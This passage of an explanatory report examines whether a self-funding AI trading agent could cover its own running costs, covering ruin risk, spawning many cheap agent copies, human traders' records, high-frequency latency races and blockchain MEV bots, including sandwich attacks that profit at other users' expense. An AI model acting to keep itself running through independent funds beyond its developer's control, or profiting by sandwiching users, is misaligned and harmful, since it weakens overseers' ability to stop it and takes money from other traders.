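The ruin formula assumes that gains and losses are independent from one day to the next, that large losses are no more common than in a normal distribution, and that m and s never change. It also assumes the agent can trade down to its last dollar. If the agent needs $2,000 to meet margin requirements and minimum order sizes, only $8,000 of its $10,000 can absorb losses, and the chance of ruin rises from 29 to 37 percent.

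Real markets have fat tails, meaning extreme moves happen more often than a normal distribution predicts, so a strategy can win small amounts for years and then lose most of the bankroll in an hour. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives an extreme example, an even-money bet that wins 99 percent of the time. The Kelly stake is 98 percent of the bankroll, and the chance of losing that stake at least once in 252 bets is 92 percent. An agent could also lose everything at once if its wallet is hacked or its exchange fails. If the chance of that is 2 percent a year, the chance over ten years is 18 percent, however well the agent trades.

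Uncertainty about the agent's edge matters even more. Suppose the agent with $10,000 considers it equally likely that its strategy makes an average of $3,000 a year after costs or loses $1,000. Its expected profit is still $1,000 a year, but the chance of ruin is about 2 percent in the good case and 100 percent in the bad one, or 51 percent overall. The agent could reduce this risk by abandoning the strategy when results are poor, but with results this noisy it would often abandon a profitable one.

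### Many cheap copies

Someone might accept these odds and start many copies of an agent, each with very little money, hoping that a few will make enough to survive. Suppose an operator divides $100,000 among 1,000 copies, and each copy needs $10,000 to support itself. If the copies make fair bets, their average wealth stays at $100 however they bet. At most one in 100 can therefore reach $10,000, which would leave about ten copies with $10,000 each and 990 with nothing.

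The operator could have skipped the gambling and given ten agents $10,000 each at the start. Gambling would leave fewer than ten survivors, because every copy has to pay for trades and model calls. If those costs used up 20 percent of the money, about eight would survive. Each survivor would have made a hundredfold return, but it would have no edge in its next trade and would eventually go broke too. The average result can improve only if someone else absorbs part of the losses, as when failed copies leave unpaid debts.

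The plan does work for someone who needs only one copy to survive. A single copy with $100 has a 1 percent chance of reaching $10,000, but with 1,000 independent copies, at least one is almost certain to get there. Those copies need $100,000 in total, however, and any that succeed still need an edge to avoid going broke later.

Copies are more useful if they already have an edge. If ten copies of the agent with a 29 percent chance of ruin each start with their own $10,000, about three will probably go broke. The chance that all ten do is about four in a million if their results are independent. Qu and colleagues also describe copies that share one wallet. The ten agents would then have $100,000 and an average profit of $10,000, but their volatility would be only about $12,600 because some would gain when others lost. The shared wallet also has about a four-in-a-million chance of ruin, so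 all ten agents would almost always survive. But Qu and colleagues point out that the developer could stop them all by withdrawing the money.

However, copies of the same agent are unlikely to trade independently. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that agents with similar models and training data may buy the same assets and sell them at the same time. In one of the DX Research Group's markets, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. If the ten copies traded identically, the shared wallet's volatility would be $40,000 and its chance of ruin would again be 29 percent.

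An operator could instead give each copy a different strategy to find a good one. Suppose five of 100 strategies have an edge, and 80 percent of those last a year, compared with 30 percent of the rest. About 32 copies would survive, and only four of them would have an edge. The operator would need more rounds of testing to identify those four. Paper trading, which uses live prices and pretend money, could run the same tests without risking capital, though the model calls would still cost as much.

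## The records of human traders, professional and amateur

Economists, regulators and exchanges have records of millions of people's trading results. One good year is weak evidence of skill, because luck can easily produce one. Researchers therefore test for persistence by ranking traders on their results in one period and checking how the same traders do in the next.

If 1,000 funds chose shares at random, 500 would finish in the top half in the first year, and about 31 of those would also finish there in each of the next four years. If many more than 31 out of 1,000 real funds do so, some of them probably have skill, or at least a lasting advantage. The test has to include funds that closed during the five years. Funds usually close after poor results, so leaving them out makes the average fund look better than it was, an error known as survivorship bias.

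### Mutual funds

In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), Mark Carhart studied 1,892 American share funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that had closed. Every January, Carhart sorted the funds into ten groups by their return in the previous year and measured each group's return over the next. The top group went on to beat the bottom group by about 8 percentage points a year.

Momentum and company size accounted for 4.6 points of that gap, and differences in fees and trading costs for another 1.7, so most of it had little to do with choosing shares well. Momentum is the tendency of shares that have risen over the past year to keep rising for some months, and last year's best funds often happened to own such shares. The rest of the gap came mainly from the worst funds, which continued to do badly. Carhart also estimated that buying shares and later selling them cost a fund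 about 0.95 percent of the amount traded.

Among thousands of funds, a few will have superb records by luck alone. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) worked out how good those lucky records should be. They took the monthly returns of 3,156 American funds from 1984 to 2006 and subtracted each fund's estimated alpha, so that every manager in the altered data had exactly enough skill to cover costs. They then built 10,000 alternative histories by drawing months at random, with repeats, a technique called bootstrapping. They used the same months for every fund because funds tend to rise and fall together.

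The real funds mostly did worse than the simulated ones, and only the very best did about as well as luck would produce. But when Fama and French added back the funds' fees, they found signs of both very good and very bad managers. They estimated that about one manager in six could beat the market by more than 1.25 percent a year before fees. An extra 1.25 percent is valuable to someone managing $1 billion, but on a $10,000 bankroll it comes to $125 a year.

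*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimates how many funds are skilled after allowing for those that pass a statistical test by luck. If 1,500 funds have no alpha, a test with a 5 percent false positive rate will pass about 75 of them. If 90 funds pass in total, only about 15 are likely to be skilled. The paper applies this reasoning to 2,076 American funds and estimates that, by the end of 2006, 75.4 percent had zero alpha after costs, 24 percent had negative alpha and 0.6 percent had positive alpha. The last figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated share of skilled funds had been 14.4 percent in 1990.

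This method may miss many skilled funds. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) tested it on simulated funds whose true alpha was plus or minus 2 percent a year, and it misclassified 65 percent of them as having zero alpha. Fund returns are so noisy that even a large edge is hard to detect.

Recent results are no better for the average manager. The index company S&P Dow Jones Indices regularly compares active funds with market indexes. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, reports that 79 percent of large-company funds trailed the S&P 500 in 2025. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, by Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, puts the figure at 67 percent for the first half of 2026. Managers did better in some less closely watched markets, such as emerging markets, where only 38 percent of funds trailed their index.

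Fees explain only part of why professional managers trail the market. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* covers accounts that managers run for large investors such as pension funds. Even before fees, 67 percent of the accounts invested in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025.

Active funds are less likely to beat index funds over longer periods. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* describes a mid-2026 study by the research firm Morningstar. Among funds that buy large, fast-growing American companies, 5 percent both survived the previous ten years and beat comparable index funds. Over twenty years, fewer than 1 percent did, and 66 percent closed.

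Whether top funds stayed on top more often than chance would predict depends on the period. Of the 338 large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49 percent stayed there in both of the next two years, about twice the 25 percent expected by chance. But of the 334 in the top half in 2021, only 4.5 percent stayed there for the next four years, compared with 6.25 percent expected by chance. None of the 164 funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there through 2025, but this is weak evidence because chance alone would have left fewer than one.

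The three-year streak may not reflect skill either. Ganti and colleagues also compared funds' results in the three years to the end of 2022 with their results in the next three years. Only 6 percent of the best quarter of large-company funds stayed in the best quarter, while 49 percent of the worst quarter moved into it. Managers' skill rarely changes that much so quickly. A likelier explanation is that funds specialize in certain kinds of shares, and that different kinds did well before and after 2022. An agent that mostly buys technology companies could likewise have several excellent years because technology shares did well.

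### Professionals who kept winning

Percentage returns can hide a manager's skill if successful funds grow until they stop beating the market, as in Berk and Green's model. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2015) therefore calculates the dollars each manager took from the market by multiplying the fund's outperformance before fees by its size. The average fund took about $3.2 million a year, and differences between managers lasted for as long as ten years. A dollar measure also suits an agent that has to cover its costs, although these managers had far more capital.

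The evidence for persistence is stronger among hedge funds, which can borrow and bet against assets more freely. In *Do Hedge Funds Deliver Alpha?* (2007), Kosowski, Naik and Teo used a bootstrap similar to Fama and French's and concluded that luck could not explain the best funds' results. They also found that performance persisted from one year to the next. When they ranked funds with a statistical method suited to short records, instead of by ordinary estimates of alpha, the later gap in alpha between the top and bottom tenths was 5.5 percentage points a year wider. In *Do Hot Hands Exist among Hedge Fund Managers?* (2010), Jagannathan, Malakhov and Novikov also found significant persistence among the best funds, but little among the worst.

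Hedge fund data are less reliable than mutual fund data because hedge funds choose whether to report to the databases. They often start reporting after a period of good returns, and many stop when they perform badly. Both studies tried to correct for this. Jagannathan and colleagues, for example, estimated how the funds that disappeared had performed, but no correction can fully replace the missing results.

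The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, has the most impressive record. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), it earned an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39 percent after fees. It had no losing year before fees. Medallion is famous because of its returns, so its record is not typical, but luck is not a plausible explanation for 31 years of such returns.

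Medallion trades by computer, so it also shows that software can earn enormous profits without a person choosing each trade. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, one of the firm's leaders, as saying that the fund was right on 50.75 percent of its trades. On even-money bets, that accuracy would yield an average profit of 1.5 percent of the stake. A trader with this edge would need about 12,000 independent bets to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead. An agent can easily place that many orders, but it would profit only if trading costs were less than 1.5 percent of the stake on each bet.

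Renaissance had mathematicians, decades of carefully cleaned data and very low trading costs. It also kept Medallion at around $10 billion by paying out profits, and eventually returned outside investors' money. Even Renaissance could not repeat Medallion's results with a different strategy. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76 percent, while the firm's largest fund for outsiders, which held its shares for longer, lost about a fifth of its value.

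### Day traders

Day traders buy and sell the same asset within a day. They usually trade their own money, so they resemble a self-funding agent more closely than fund managers do. The most complete records come from Taiwan, where Brad Barber, Yi-Tsung Lee, Yu-Jane Liu and Terrance Odean obtained data on every stock exchange trade from 1992 to 2006. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014), they ranked day traders by their results in one year and tracked them through the next.

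The 500 best traders earned 61.3 basis points a day before costs and 37.9 after. Day traders near the bottom of the ranking lost 11.5 basis points a day before costs and 28.9 after. The best traders' success continued into a year that was not used to select them, so luck is an unlikely explanation. At 37.9 basis points, an agent would have to turn over about $6,300 a day to cover a running cost of $24.

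Barber and colleagues estimated that fewer than 1 percent of day traders could reliably make money after costs. Their later paper, *Learning, Fast or Slow* (2020), found that 97 percent were likely to lose money in future day trading. People who lost were more likely to quit than people who won, but traders with a history of losses still accounted for 74 percent of the volume.

In *Day Trading for a Living?* (2020), Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti tracked everyone who began day trading Brazilian stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of the 1,551 people who continued for more than 300 trading days, 97 percent lost money. Only 0.4 percent earned more than $54 a day, the starting pay of a bank teller. The researchers found no sign that people improved with practice.

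The most successful trader in the Brazilian study made an average of $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, the standard error of that average is about $150, so even the best result was only about two standard errors above zero. A few of the 1,551 traders could have done that well by luck. The study therefore provides much weaker evidence of skill than the Taiwanese one, which tested its winners again in a second year.

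### Leveraged products and crypto

India's market regulator, SEBI, studied more than 10 million individuals who traded stock futures and options in the three years to March 2024. It found that 93 percent lost money and their losses exceeded 1.8 trillion rupees, or about $21 billion. Only 1 percent made more than 100,000 rupees (about $1,200) after costs over the whole period. In the following year, 91 percent lost money and net losses totaled about 1.06 trillion rupees.

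Brokerage, exchange fees and other transaction costs came to about 500 billion rupees over the three years, a little over a quarter of the losses. Most of the rest went to better traders, since one side's gain on a derivative is the other side's loss. Lower fees would have reduced these people's losses, but most of them would still have lost money.

Contracts for difference pay the change in an asset's price and usually involve leverage. Before the European Securities and Markets Authority restricted them in 2018, national regulators had found that between 74 and 89 percent of retail accounts lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client. The authority capped leverage and required each broker to publish the percentage of its retail accounts that had lost money in the past year. These percentages don't show how much of the losses came from bad forecasts and how much from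 the cost of spreads and overnight financing.

Evidence on crypto investors is less direct. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, used downloads of crypto exchange apps in 95 countries to estimate when people had started buying (Cornelli, Doerr, Frost and Gambacorta, *Crypto Shocks and Retail Losses*, 2023). If each new user had bought $100 of bitcoin in the month of the download and every month afterward, the median investor would have lost $431 of about $900 invested by December 2022. The researchers also found that large holders tended to sell during the crashes of 2022 while smaller ones bought.

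That calculation depends heavily on its end date. Bitcoin traded near $17,000 in December 2022 and above $100,000 two years later, so anyone who kept the coins until then would have made money. The estimate mostly measures the risk of buying after a price has risen, and an agent that bought bitcoin at the same time would have faced the same fall.

### Prediction-market accounts

The newest records come from prediction markets, where a contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The two largest are Kalshi, an exchange regulated in the United States, and Polymarket, which records trades on a public blockchain. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) analyzes more than 400 million Kalshi trades from between July 2021 and May 2026. It estimates that ordinary users lost $583.5 million, including $371.6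 million on sports.

The estimate treats everyone who accepted an existing offer, known as a taker, as an ordinary user. Professionals also accept offers, and some amateurs post their own, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The loss is about 1.8 percent of the $32 billion traded, an average that gives large traders the most weight. The Roosevelt Institute also cites a study in which the median prediction-market user lost 8 percent of the money bet, compared with 5 percent for the median sportsbook user.

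In Kalshi's own account data, traders' results vary with how actively they trade. For *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) obtained anonymized records of Kalshi's election markets covering the month before the 2024 US election.

| Trades placed | Share of users | Share of money traded | Return per dollar traded, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
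| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Only the busiest 0.2 percent of users made money as a group. An agent that matched their 1.5 percent return on the amount traded would need to trade about $1,600 a day to earn $24. But placing thousands of trades would not by itself make a losing trader profitable, since people with a good strategy have more reason to keep trading. The results also depended partly on the 2024 U.S. presidential election. People who traded once put 73 percent of their money on Kamala Harris, while the busiest traders put 64 percent on Donald Trump, who won.

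The 2026 midterm elections offer a second, smaller test. Trading on them reached $2.7 billion, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections (Radde, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*). An analysis of Polymarket's accounts found that more than half lost money and that the top 1 percent took 91 percent of the profits, or roughly $23 million, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

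Profits are similarly concentrated over longer periods. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1 percent of profitable users made 76.5 percent of the gains. Many of the other accounts hardly count as attempts to earn a living. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* reports a Bloomberg analysis of 2 million accounts active since early 2025, which found that almost half had made or lost less than $10. Only 823 of the high-volume accounts had made more than $100,000.

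Concentrated profits don't prove skill, because a few people who make large bets will win a lot by chance. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes a study by Gomez-Cram and colleagues that tries to separate skill from luck in 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. They simulated each account 10,000 times, keeping its events, bet sizes and timing but randomly switching which side it took. An account counted as skilled if its actual profit was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. By this test, 3.1 percent of accounts were skilled, 29 percent were lucky winners and nearly all the rest were losers.

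When the researchers classified accounts using some of the events and checked them on others, 44 percent of the skilled accounts kept that label. Studies of mutual fund managers typically find about 10 percent. However, the researchers chose the second group of events at random, so both groups came from the same years. An account whose advantage disappeared halfway through could still have kept the label.

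*Whether Is Not When* (2026) applies a stricter split by time to bets on when an event would happen. Of the accounts that seemed skilled in the earlier half of these markets, 22.5 percent seemed skilled in the later half, compared with 9 percent of other accounts. Between 1.4 and 3.8 percent of accounts had real skill, which is close to the overall figure from Gomez-Cram and colleagues.

Since Polymarket's trades are public, an agent could try to copy successful traders instead of finding profitable trades itself. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tested this with simulated and real orders and found that following accounts with large past profits did not reliably make money. Some of those accounts had probably been lucky. A copier also buys after the original trade, often at a worse price.

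### What carries over to an agent

An agent pays the same fees as a person. *Kalshi's favorite lie*, by howgamblingworks, gives the example of buying 100 contracts at 50 cents each on an event with a 50 percent chance of happening. Someone who accepts an existing offer pays a $1.75 fee, risking $51.75 to win $48.25, an expected loss of 3.4 percent. Someone who was right 50.75 percent of the time, like Medallion, would still lose an average of $1 on each such bet. If they instead posted an offer and waited, they would pay a fee of only about 44 cents and make an average of 31 cents, provided that the people who accepted the offer were not better informed.

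Commissions and taxes can cost traders more than poor choices of shares. In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (2009), Barber and colleagues calculated that trading reduced the returns of individual investors in Taiwan by 3.8 percentage points a year. Commissions and taxes made up about two-thirds of that loss. An AI agent that traded as often would have paid the same commissions and taxes.

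AI agents would also face the competition that human traders face, which has become harder since most of these studies. The Roosevelt Institute cites one prediction-market firm that spends more than $200,000 a year on data feeds, servers and AI coding agents. An agent may also be trading against someone with inside knowledge. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information to make about $410,000 on thirteen Polymarket trades.

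Some human weaknesses are less likely to affect software. A program doesn't get tired, and it can follow a limit on losses when people would often hold on in the hope of a recovery. Odean (1998), in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, examined 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker and found that investors sold 14.8 percent of their available winners but only 9.8 percent of their losers. The winners they sold went on to do better than the losers they kept. But a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about trading and might imitate this habit unless its harness prevents it.

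The human records are better evidence of how hard trading is than of an agent's odds of failure. Even among people who traded for 300 days, or who managed money professionally, few had an edge that lasted. But most day traders and app users had little preparation, and many were trading partly for fun. A capable agent could test a strategy on old data first, trade tiny amounts while it learned, and stop if the results were poor. The 97 percent loss rate in the Brazilian study therefore does not mean that an agent is that likely to lose money.

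Overtrading could affect agents as much as people. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Barber and Odean examined the trading of 66,465 American households from 1991 to 1996. The fifth that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year, while the market returned 17.9 percent. Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders earned about the same, so the extra trades mostly added expense. Barber and Odean attributed the overtrading to overconfidence. An agent might overtrade simply because someone told it to trade and asks it for a decision every 15 minutes.

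Barber and Odean compared each household's actual return with what its portfolio at the start of the year would have earned without any trades. This method works equally well for agents. If an agent regularly does worse than its untouched portfolio, its owner could save trading fees and the cost of model calls by asking it to decide less often.

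## What established trading firms and blockchain bots already take

Most of the traders in those records were people. In today's large markets, an agent would often trade against specialized firms' software, and some of the steadiest profits go to whichever firm reacts first.

### How a latency race works

Many shares trade on several exchanges at once. Suppose a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares of a company at $10.01 on each of two exchanges. A large buyer on the first exchange pushes the price there up to about $10.05. The $10.01 offer on the second exchange is now stale, meaning it no longer reflects the latest price. Anyone who buys those shares at $10.01 and sells them on the first exchange at $10.04 makes $30 before fees.

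The market maker sees the same price change and sends a message to cancel the offer, while several trading firms send orders to buy. The second exchange processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Only the firm whose buy order arrives first gets the shares, and nobody profits if the cancellation arrives before it. Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response. Everyone involved has the same information, so better analysis doesn't help.

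Ordinary market data show only the winners of these races, so *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including failed orders and cancellations. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the median gap was 46 microseconds. The races in each share lasted a combined 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume.

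The average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner would have lost money one second later. Six firms won 82 percent of the races and accounted for 87 percent of the defeats, so even the fastest firms often lost to one another. Despite the small average, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

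A language model that took one second to answer would be late by more than 20,000 times the median gap. It could still be caught in races involuntarily if it left limit orders on an exchange, because some would be stale and fill just after the price had moved against it. Traders outside the top six were in this position. They supplied 58 percent of the volume traded in races but took only about 20 percent. The risk is lower in less active shares. The next 250 companies averaged 70 races a day, and about a quarter of those companies had hardly any.

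### What the fastest firms earn

High-frequency firms trade in large volumes and typically hold each position for seconds or minutes. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) covers 16 of these firms trading 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. The median firm earned 9 percent a year on its estimated capital, before fees and other costs, and a firm at the 90th percentile earned 89 percent. About a quarter lost money.

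A firm's speed relative to its rivals mattered more than its absolute speed. The fastest firm's quickest reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, yet revenue stayed about as concentrated. In a typical month, the fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as firms outside the top five. It made about the same profit per krona traded as they did but reached more opportunities first. New entrants were slower, earned less and were more likely to quit.

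*The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) found that high-frequency firms made more than $23 million in August 2010 from one futures contract on the S&P 500. Most of that money came from other active traders, and some from small retail traders. The median firm had a Sharpe ratio of 4.5. The ruin formula implies that an agent with that ratio, costing $10 a day, would need a bankroll of only about $1,100 to keep its chance of ruin to 5 percent. Fast trading would therefore suit an agent with little money, if it could win the races to trade first.

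The largest trading firms have many sources of income besides latency races. Jane Street, an American firm that trades its own money, reportedly had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion in 2024, or $56 million a day. The yearly figure is about four times the estimated worldwide value of latency races in shares.

### What a newcomer lacks

Firms that compete on speed rent server space inside an exchange's data center (co-location) and use microwave links to carry prices between distant exchanges. When the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012, three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down. Baron and colleagues found that revenue improved more at the firms that moved up than at those that moved down. Seven firms are a very small sample, but the comparison suggests that buying speed increases a firm's revenue.

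The accounts of Virtu, a publicly traded high-frequency firm, indicate what these advantages cost. According to Baron and colleagues, Virtu had trading revenue of $757.5 million in 2015. It spent about $68 million on communications and data, $33 million on equipment and $54 million on interest and similar financing costs. After these and its other trading costs, it kept 45 percent of its revenue. Its listing prospectus reported one losing day in 1,238. An agent could buy some of the same data, but a $50,000-a-year feed would use up a $10,000 bankroll in about ten weeks.

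Large firms also pay lower trading fees. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) puts the lowest fee for accepting an existing offer on Binance, a large crypto exchange, at about 1.7 basis points. On a $10,000 trade, a large firm paying that rate would spend about $1.70, while an agent paying 10 basis points would spend $10. Some exchanges also pay rebates to traders who post offers that others accept, so a market maker that receives rebates can profit from trades on which another trader would only break even.

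Credit matters because many of these trades earn a tiny percentage of a large position. An established firm can borrow from banks, which know its owners and have seen its accounts. An agent would have to rely mostly on perpetual futures or on crypto loans backed by collateral. Borrowing through a perpetual future costs about 11 percent a year at the funding rate assumed earlier.

Some market makers also pay retail brokers for their customers' orders. These customers seldom know more than the market maker, so their orders carry little risk of adverse selection. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, the break-even selling price was $6.50 with one informed customer in ten. If a firm bought orders from a group in which only one in fifty was informed, it would break even at $6.10. It could charge these customers $6.49, a cent less than on the exchange, and make an average of 39 cents per share. The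 customers left on the exchange would be better informed on average, so posting offers there would be riskier for an agent.

### Professional market makers on Kalshi

Trading firms have also entered prediction markets. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*, reports that most of Kalshi's market makers are sophisticated institutions, including quantitative trading firms and hedge funds, which receive special benefits from Kalshi. Susquehanna, a large American trading firm, began making markets there in 2024. Kalshi also has an affiliated market maker, Kalshi Trading. Its advertising, however, emphasizes that users trade with one another.

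An agent that accepts an offer on Kalshi may therefore be trading with one of these firms. If it posts its own offers, it competes with them for the customers who know least. In Crane and Strumpf's data, the busiest 0.2 percent of users were the only group that made money, and some of them were probably professional firms.

### One arbitrage, from pending transaction to block

Microseconds usually matter less on a blockchain, because transactions take effect in batches called blocks. Ethereum, one of the main blockchains for trading, can add a new block every 12 seconds. Whoever builds a block chooses which transactions go into it and in what order, and the profit available from that choice is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

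Suppose two automated market maker pools, A and B, each hold 500 tokens and $1 million, so both price the token at $2,000. Each pool sets its prices so that its number of tokens multiplied by its number of dollars stays constant. A customer submits a transaction to buy 10 tokens from pool A. While the transaction is pending, a bot called a searcher sees it and calculates that it will leave pool A with 490 tokens and about $1,020,408. That will raise pool A's price to about $2,082, while pool B will still charge $2,000.

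The searcher prepares one transaction that buys 5 tokens from pool B for $10,101 and sells them to pool A for $10,307. The two prices then match again, and the searcher has made $206, or about $196 after pool fees of 0.05 percent on each trade. It can write the transaction so that both trades fail unless they are profitable together. It needs very little capital because it can borrow the $10,101 with a flash loan, which it repays within the same transaction.

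Other searchers can see the same $196. Each sends its transaction to companies that assemble blocks, called builders, and offers to pay for the place directly after the customer's trade. A searcher that offers $100 will lose to one that offers $120. The builders then bid against one another to supply the next block, and the winning builder pays its bid to a validator, the participant whose turn it is to add a block. This competition passes much of the searcher's profit to the builder and the validator.

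Philip Daian and colleagues described an earlier version of this contest in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), when bots bid publicly by repeatedly resubmitting their transactions with higher fees. Searchers on Ethereum now usually send sealed bids to builders.

### How much the bots keep

*Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.2 million MEV transactions on Ethereum from September 2024 to August 2025. Searchers extracted $168.5 million and paid builders $101.3 million of it. In the table, a backrun is a trade placed directly after someone else's, as in the example. A liquidation repays part of a borrower's loan in exchange for discounted collateral. A sandwich makes money by worsening another user's price.

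| Type | Value extracted | Average share paid per transaction | Total paid to builders | Left for searchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | $66.5 million | 95% | $57.8 million | $8.7 million |
| Other arbitrage | $52.6 million | 67% | $18.3 million | $34.3 million |
| Backrun | $28.2 million | 76% | $18.3 million | $9.9 million |
| Liquidation | $21.2 million | 68% | $7.0 million | $14.2 million |

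At the average rate for backruns, the searcher in the example would pay $149 and keep $47. In the "other arbitrage" category, searchers paid an average of 67 percent per transaction but only 35 percent of the total value, so they must have paid a much smaller share on some of the largest opportunities. An agent that captured one-thousandth of the $34.3 million left over would have made about $94 a day, nearly four times a daily running cost of $24.

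However, half of these arbitrages were worth about $3 or less, and a searcher that paid the average share would keep about $1. A bot therefore needs many small arbitrages or a few large ones, and established searchers win most of the money. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) groups the searchers behind 577,264 Ethereum arbitrages from 2023 by strategy. In each group, a small fraction of the bots made more than 60 percent of the profit.

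Newer blockchains have lower fees, which lets bots send transactions that check for an arbitrage as they run. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) notes that the vast majority of these attempts extract nothing. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) studied Base, Coinbase's low-cost network built on Ethereum, from June 2025 to February 2026. Bots using this method accounted for 23 percent of arbitrage activity but 95 percent of spam. Higher minimum fees drove out bots with too few successes to pay for their failures, although launches of new tokens temporarily made the method more attractive. An agent could start on such a network with little money, but it would have to keep paying for failed attempts.

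### Arbitrage between centralised and on-chain exchanges

A pool's price changes only when someone trades with it, so it can lag behind a rising price on a centralised exchange such as Binance. A searcher can then buy the asset from the pool and sell it on Binance, largely at the expense of the people who deposited the pool's assets. Wu and colleagues estimate that 19 major searchers made $233.8 million from such trades between August 2023 and March 2025, before paying builders. Three of them made 73 percent of it, and their share reached about 90 percent by early 2025. Only 11 of the 23 major searchers initially identified in the study were still active by then.

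Some of the leading searchers have close ties to builders. One of them, SCP, made an estimated $71.1 million, paid builders $57.4 million and kept 19 percent. But SCP and the builder beaverbuild are parts of the same operation, so some of the payments stayed within it. An independent agent that paid the same share would have recovered none of that money.

Several smaller searchers kept a larger share by trading less popular tokens, where price gaps are wider but large trades would move the price too much. The one with the lowest volume, which Wu and colleagues call Poppy, kept about $200,700 of its estimated $371,700 in revenue if it paid Binance's lowest fee, or about $171,000 if it paid 10 basis points. The lower amount would cover an agent costing $1 an hour for more than 19 years.

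Poppy's result is good evidence that a small operation can profit, but it doesn't show how likely a new one is to succeed. Wu and colleagues chose searchers with high trading volumes, so the sample leaves out most of those that failed early. Another searcher in the sample lost about $180,000. The profit estimates are also upper limits and exclude server and staff costs. An agent would need money on both sides of the trade and a verified account at a centralised exchange.

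### Profits at other users' expense

In a sandwich attack, a bot trades immediately before and after a customer's order so that the customer gets a worse price and the bot profits from the difference. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) identified 3,126 victim transactions that users had sent through private channels on Ethereum in November and December 2024. The victims lost $409,237, or about $131 per transaction, and the attackers made $293,786.

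The sums are much larger on Solana, a faster and cheaper blockchain. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) counted 28.0 million attacks there between July 2023 and June 2026 in *No Place to Hide*. The 8,631 bots responsible made $383.4 million before fees and $345.2 million after, an average of about $40,000 per bot, though a few bots may have made most of it. On Ethereum, seven bots that probably had one owner carried out the attacks on privately submitted transactions and spent 59 percent of their $622,358 in revenue on fees.

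*How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) examined sandwich attacks on rollups, which are cheaper networks that record their results on Ethereum. On rollups that keep pending transactions private, the attacks were rare and their median net return was negative. Even where sandwiching is profitable, it does not show that an agent could support itself without harming other users.

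### Competing without being the fastest

An agent could avoid most of these races by holding its positions for hours or days, and it would then have little use for co-location or a special relationship with a block builder. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage adds about half a basis point to the cost of trading. That is 5 cents on a $1,000 order, compared with about $4 for the spread, slippage and fees in the earlier example of a $1,000 trade.

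An AI agent that traded more slowly would still pay higher fees than a large firm, pay more to borrow, and have less data. It would also need a reason to expect a price to rise, and large firms make forecasts over hours and days too. Slower trading also makes it harder to learn whether a strategy works. At ten independent bets a day, a trader with the Medallion fund's accuracy would need more than three years to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead.

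The agent could instead write a fast bot that trades without calling the model for each trade, so the bot's reaction time would not depend on the model. Models can now write complex software, so the agent would not need to hire programmers. On a stock exchange, the bot would still lose to equally good code on a server closer to the exchange. It would have a better chance on a blockchain, where flash loans can replace capital for some trades and independent searchers can submit bids to builders. Arbitrage between related prediction-market contracts may require less speed.

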